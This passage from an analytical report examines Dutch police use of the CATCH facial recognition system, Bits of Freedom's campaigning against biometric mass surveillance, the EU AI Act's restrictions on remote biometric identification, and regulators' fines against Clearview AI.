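| 2023 | 1,693 | 1,033 | 424 | 41% |
| 2024 | 2,022 | 884 | 499 | 56% |

The police judged a smaller share of photos suitable in 2024 than in 2023. This stricter selection may have raised the match rate, so the increase doesn't prove that the software improved. The figures also leave out how many matches helped solve a case.

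Better software mostly helps searches like these, because it should find more suspects and produce fewer false leads. Houwing's claim is stronger for live cameras, where a system that recognised every passer-by would end anonymity in the street. But the two uses are connected, because ordinary camera footage becomes more useful for identifying people as CATCH improves.

Van Weel also gave no figures when members of parliament asked how many people the police arrest or question because of a false match, and whether error rates are the same for all skin colours and sexes. He referred instead to the experts' checks and an American evaluation of the software. Those checks can catch mistakes, but they don't address Houwing's concern that an accurate system could reinforce inequality.

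Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch Data Protection Authority, takes a position between Houwing's and the government's. According to the Dutch trade publication Security Management, he accepts that facial recognition can help catch criminals but would allow it only in very exceptional cases, with the police managing their own software and database under strict supervision. The police's use of CATCH is hard to reconcile with that limit, since they submit photos in cases including bank card fraud and burglary as well as murder and terrorism.

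### New police uses

Houwing's warning about function creep has more support. In February 2023 the government told parliament about a police framework for new uses of facial recognition. The police presented it as a guide to using the technology carefully and for specific purposes.

Houwing and Maaike Zeeuw of Amnesty International objected that the police would be judging their own plans by their own rules. In their letter of 12 April 2023, *Input Bits of Freedom & Amnesty International voor het CD Politie*, they asked parliament to stop the experiments until there were safeguards and a legal basis. They thought no law could justify facial recognition that captures large numbers of people who are not suspected of anything, and they wanted it banned. They left open whether the police could use the technology against individual suspects. In 2020 Houwing had warned against creating even a limited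 legal basis for face surveillance, so asking for one was a small shift, but her position on mass surveillance had not changed.

A year later she sent the Data Protection Authority a tip about the new uses. Bits of Freedom (2024) reported six applications under the framework and said the police had approved at least one, for a system called FaceF1nder. It had filed a freedom of information request for the privacy impact assessment and the advice of the police's data protection officer. It concluded from the response that neither existed, and that the officer had found out about the new uses only by asking.

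The government later rejected a licence requirement for facial recognition, partly because data protection law already demands an impact assessment (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2024). Two months after that letter, Van Weel told parliament that the police did not need an explicit legal basis if they followed existing law and took precautions such as an impact assessment. If Bits of Freedom was right, the police had skipped the impact assessment. Van Weel also said that the police's review committee knew of no current experiments.

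### Work with European partners

Houwing was already working with other European organisations when she wrote her opinion. In *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (May 2020), Jakubowska and Naranjo called on behalf of EDRi's 44 member organisations for a permanent end to biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. They credited Houwing as one of the most important contributors to the paper's research, drafting and review.

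According to the paper, at least fifteen European countries had experimented with such technology in public. It called on governments to stop and to disclose what they were using, and on the European Commission to end any funding for it and go to court if necessary. Its main demand was a ban, whereas Houwing's opinion put enforcement first. But the paper also asked for better-funded regulators, so the two differ partly in emphasis.

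Her known articles for EDRi are about the intelligence services, but she appears in its work on facial recognition as a contributor and in quotations. In *Biometric mass surveillance flourishes in Germany and the Netherlands* (2021), an EDRi press release about a study it had commissioned, she said that the police database held the faces of 1 in 12 people in the Netherlands, often without justification. She had used the same figure in 2020, when she put the total at 1.4 million people. That figure is out of date, as the police counted 868,900 people, or about 1 in 20, in December 2023.

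Bits of Freedom also belongs to Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European organisations campaigning for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. In July 2022 Houwing spoke about the campaign at the hacker camp MCH2022, with two speakers who used the names kantorkel and e-punc. Their talk, *Reclaiming our faces* (kantorkel, Houwing and e-punc, 2022), covered Clearview AI and PimEyes, search engines that find other pictures of a face online. Campaigners had filed complaints about them in several European countries. According to the talk's summary, regulators did nothing for a long time, although there were some first successes. The speakers also described using freedom of information requests to find out where else authorities and companies were using biometric surveillance.

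The summary concludes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, "does not protect against biometric surveillance". This is more pessimistic than Houwing's 2020 opinion, though the three speakers share responsibility for it. It also seems to conflict with *Biometric surveillance*, an undated Bits of Freedom position statement, which says that privacy law already prohibits the practice and that new regulation is unnecessary. The two views are compatible if the law is clear but regulators fail to enforce it. Houwing had been willing to add an explicit ban in that situation, and the EU's AI Act was a chance to get one.

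### The speech in the European Parliament

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act banned real-time identification, in which a system recognises people as cameras film them, but not "post" identification, in which it searches stored images afterwards. More than twenty Reclaim Your Face activists went to Brussels in November 2022 to argue for a broader ban, according to EDRi's *Reclaim Your Face movement gathered in Brussels* (2022). Bits of Freedom was one of five organisations that spoke at a meeting in the European Parliament on 8 November.

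Bits of Freedom published the speech as *A limited ban on biometric surveillance undermines its own potential*, without naming the speaker. The Greens/EFA programme, *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022), lists organisations rather than individual activists, so the speech is attributed here to Bits of Freedom.

The speaker argued that "real-time" is a vague term. Viewers still consider a tennis match live when it is broadcast with a 50-second delay, but technologists could disagree about whether it is. A ban on real-time identification might also encourage the police to store more footage and search it later. These searches can reveal even more than live ones, including which other demonstrations a protester attended or which sources a journalist met.

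CATCH was the main example. According to the speech, its criminal database contained the faces of more than 1.5 million people in December 2021, and the police's migrant database held another 6.5 million pictures. The police carried out about 1,000 searches a year and found a match in around 10% of them. They could not show how much the searches helped investigations, or whether they could have identified the same people less intrusively.

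The figures on searches were roughly right for 2022, when the police found a match for 12% of the photos submitted. But the police rejected many of those photos as unsuitable before searching. The match rate for usable photos was 21%, and it has risen considerably since. The speaker's objection that the police could not show the benefits is stronger, because a count of matches doesn't answer it.

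The migrant database is also an example of function creep, because the police can use its photographs of foreigners in criminal investigations. Van Weel stressed that they do so only a few times a year, as a last resort and with a judge's authorisation.

The European Data Protection Board, the umbrella body of national regulators, supported the wider demand. In its guidelines, it backed a ban on all remote biometric identification in public spaces and said that identifying people afterwards is not necessarily less intrusive, according to Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouders wijzen de weg naar een breder verbod op gezichtsherkenning*. In a later Austrian case of such identification, police compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces, which led to a criminal investigation of an innocent person, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use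 of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group. The Austrian regulator ruled the police's actions unlawful after the group complained.

### What the AI Act bans

The campaign got only part of what it wanted. Kindt (2025), in *EU biometric data regulation*, explains that the AI Act of June 2024 forbids the police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

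- a targeted search for victims or missing persons
- a serious threat to life or safety, or of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in certain serious crimes

A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law, and a court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand.

The act does not ban retrospective identification but generally treats systems used for it as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on accuracy, record keeping and human oversight. Social Europe had reported that even the European Parliament's version, which it credited to years of work by 80 civil society groups, did not fully cover retrospective identification. The act also treats real-time use by companies and by public bodies outside law enforcement as high-risk and does not ban it, although data protection law still applies.

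The final wording partly addresses the problem in the tennis example. The Dutch justice ministry says "real-time" includes identification without significant delay, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. But someone still has to decide what counts as a significant delay, and Kindt expects the terms to remain open to discussion.

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking them can lead to fines of up to €35 million. The EU has since amended the act. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* on a further prohibition that started on 2 December 2026.

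The start date for the duties on high-risk systems is less certain. Van Weel thought CATCH would very probably count as high-risk and expected the duties to start in August 2026, whereas Kindt gave August 2027. The amendments may have changed either date. The public will learn little from the duty to register these systems, because police systems go into a part of the EU database that only regulators can see.

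In December 2024 the Dutch government was still examining whether it wanted exceptions to the real-time ban. It was also considering whether to give the police's existing use of facial recognition a firmer legal basis, as Houwing and Amnesty had called for in 2023. According to the Blavatnik School, the Dutch code of criminal procedure still had no explicit rules on AI in June 2026.

### Clearview AI

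The AI Act also bans the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases. Kindt cites Clearview AI, the American company that Houwing had discussed at MCH2022, as an example.

Clearview is also the company Houwing left unnamed in her interview with the Adessium Foundation. Bits of Freedom's *DPA acts on our tip about illegal facial recognition database* (2024) names it and says she gave the Dutch Data Protection Authority the access request that had turned up her own photos. The article dates Bits of Freedom's tip to April 2023, and the organisation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) also gives 2023. But in the interview Houwing dated the discovery to 2024, perhaps because the authority announced its fine that year.

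Bits of Freedom suspected that the Dutch police had used Clearview. BuzzFeed News had reported in 2021 that the police had run between 51 and 100 searches. The responsible minister replied, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, that the police denied this and that he could not verify the report. The police had found no sign of Clearview in their accounts or digital investigation departments.

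Bits of Freedom's *Clearview* (2024) also treats the ministers' careful wording about real-time recognition as suspicious. This is weak evidence, because Clearview searches photos that users upload. The BuzzFeed report is more specific, but police use of Clearview remains unproven.

The authority confirmed in June 2023 that it was investigating Clearview. In PONT Data&Privacy's *AP puts Clearview under magnifying glass* (2023), Houwing said she was glad the authority was "finally" acting and wanted Clearview to delete Dutch faces, as regulators elsewhere had demanded for their own citizens. Clearview's director, Hoan Ton-That, replied that the company had no office or customers in the EU and that European privacy law did not apply to it. In the Adessium interview, however, Houwing said the database was in use in the Netherlands.

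The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million on 16 May 2024 and issued four orders to end the violations, according to the Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024). It announced the decision in September. Clearview would owe up to €5.1 million more if it did not comply. The tip may well have helped, since the investigation became public two months after it. But Greek, British, Italian and French regulators had already fined the company, so the Dutch authority had other reasons to act.

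Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Collecting the money is harder. In 2023 France fined Clearview again because it had not paid its first fine of €20 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

Clearview AI was still fighting a £7.5 million fine in Britain in October 2026, when the case reached the Court of Appeal (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

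The case supports Houwing's view that enforcement is the main weakness, but it also shows a limit of her fallback, an explicit ban. A ban can settle what the law forbids, but a regulator would have the same trouble collecting a fine under the AI Act from a company with no base in Europe. The Dutch authority has therefore considered penalising Clearview's directors personally. It has also looked into targeting Dutch customers, who would be easier to reach, but it would first have to prove that Clearview has any.
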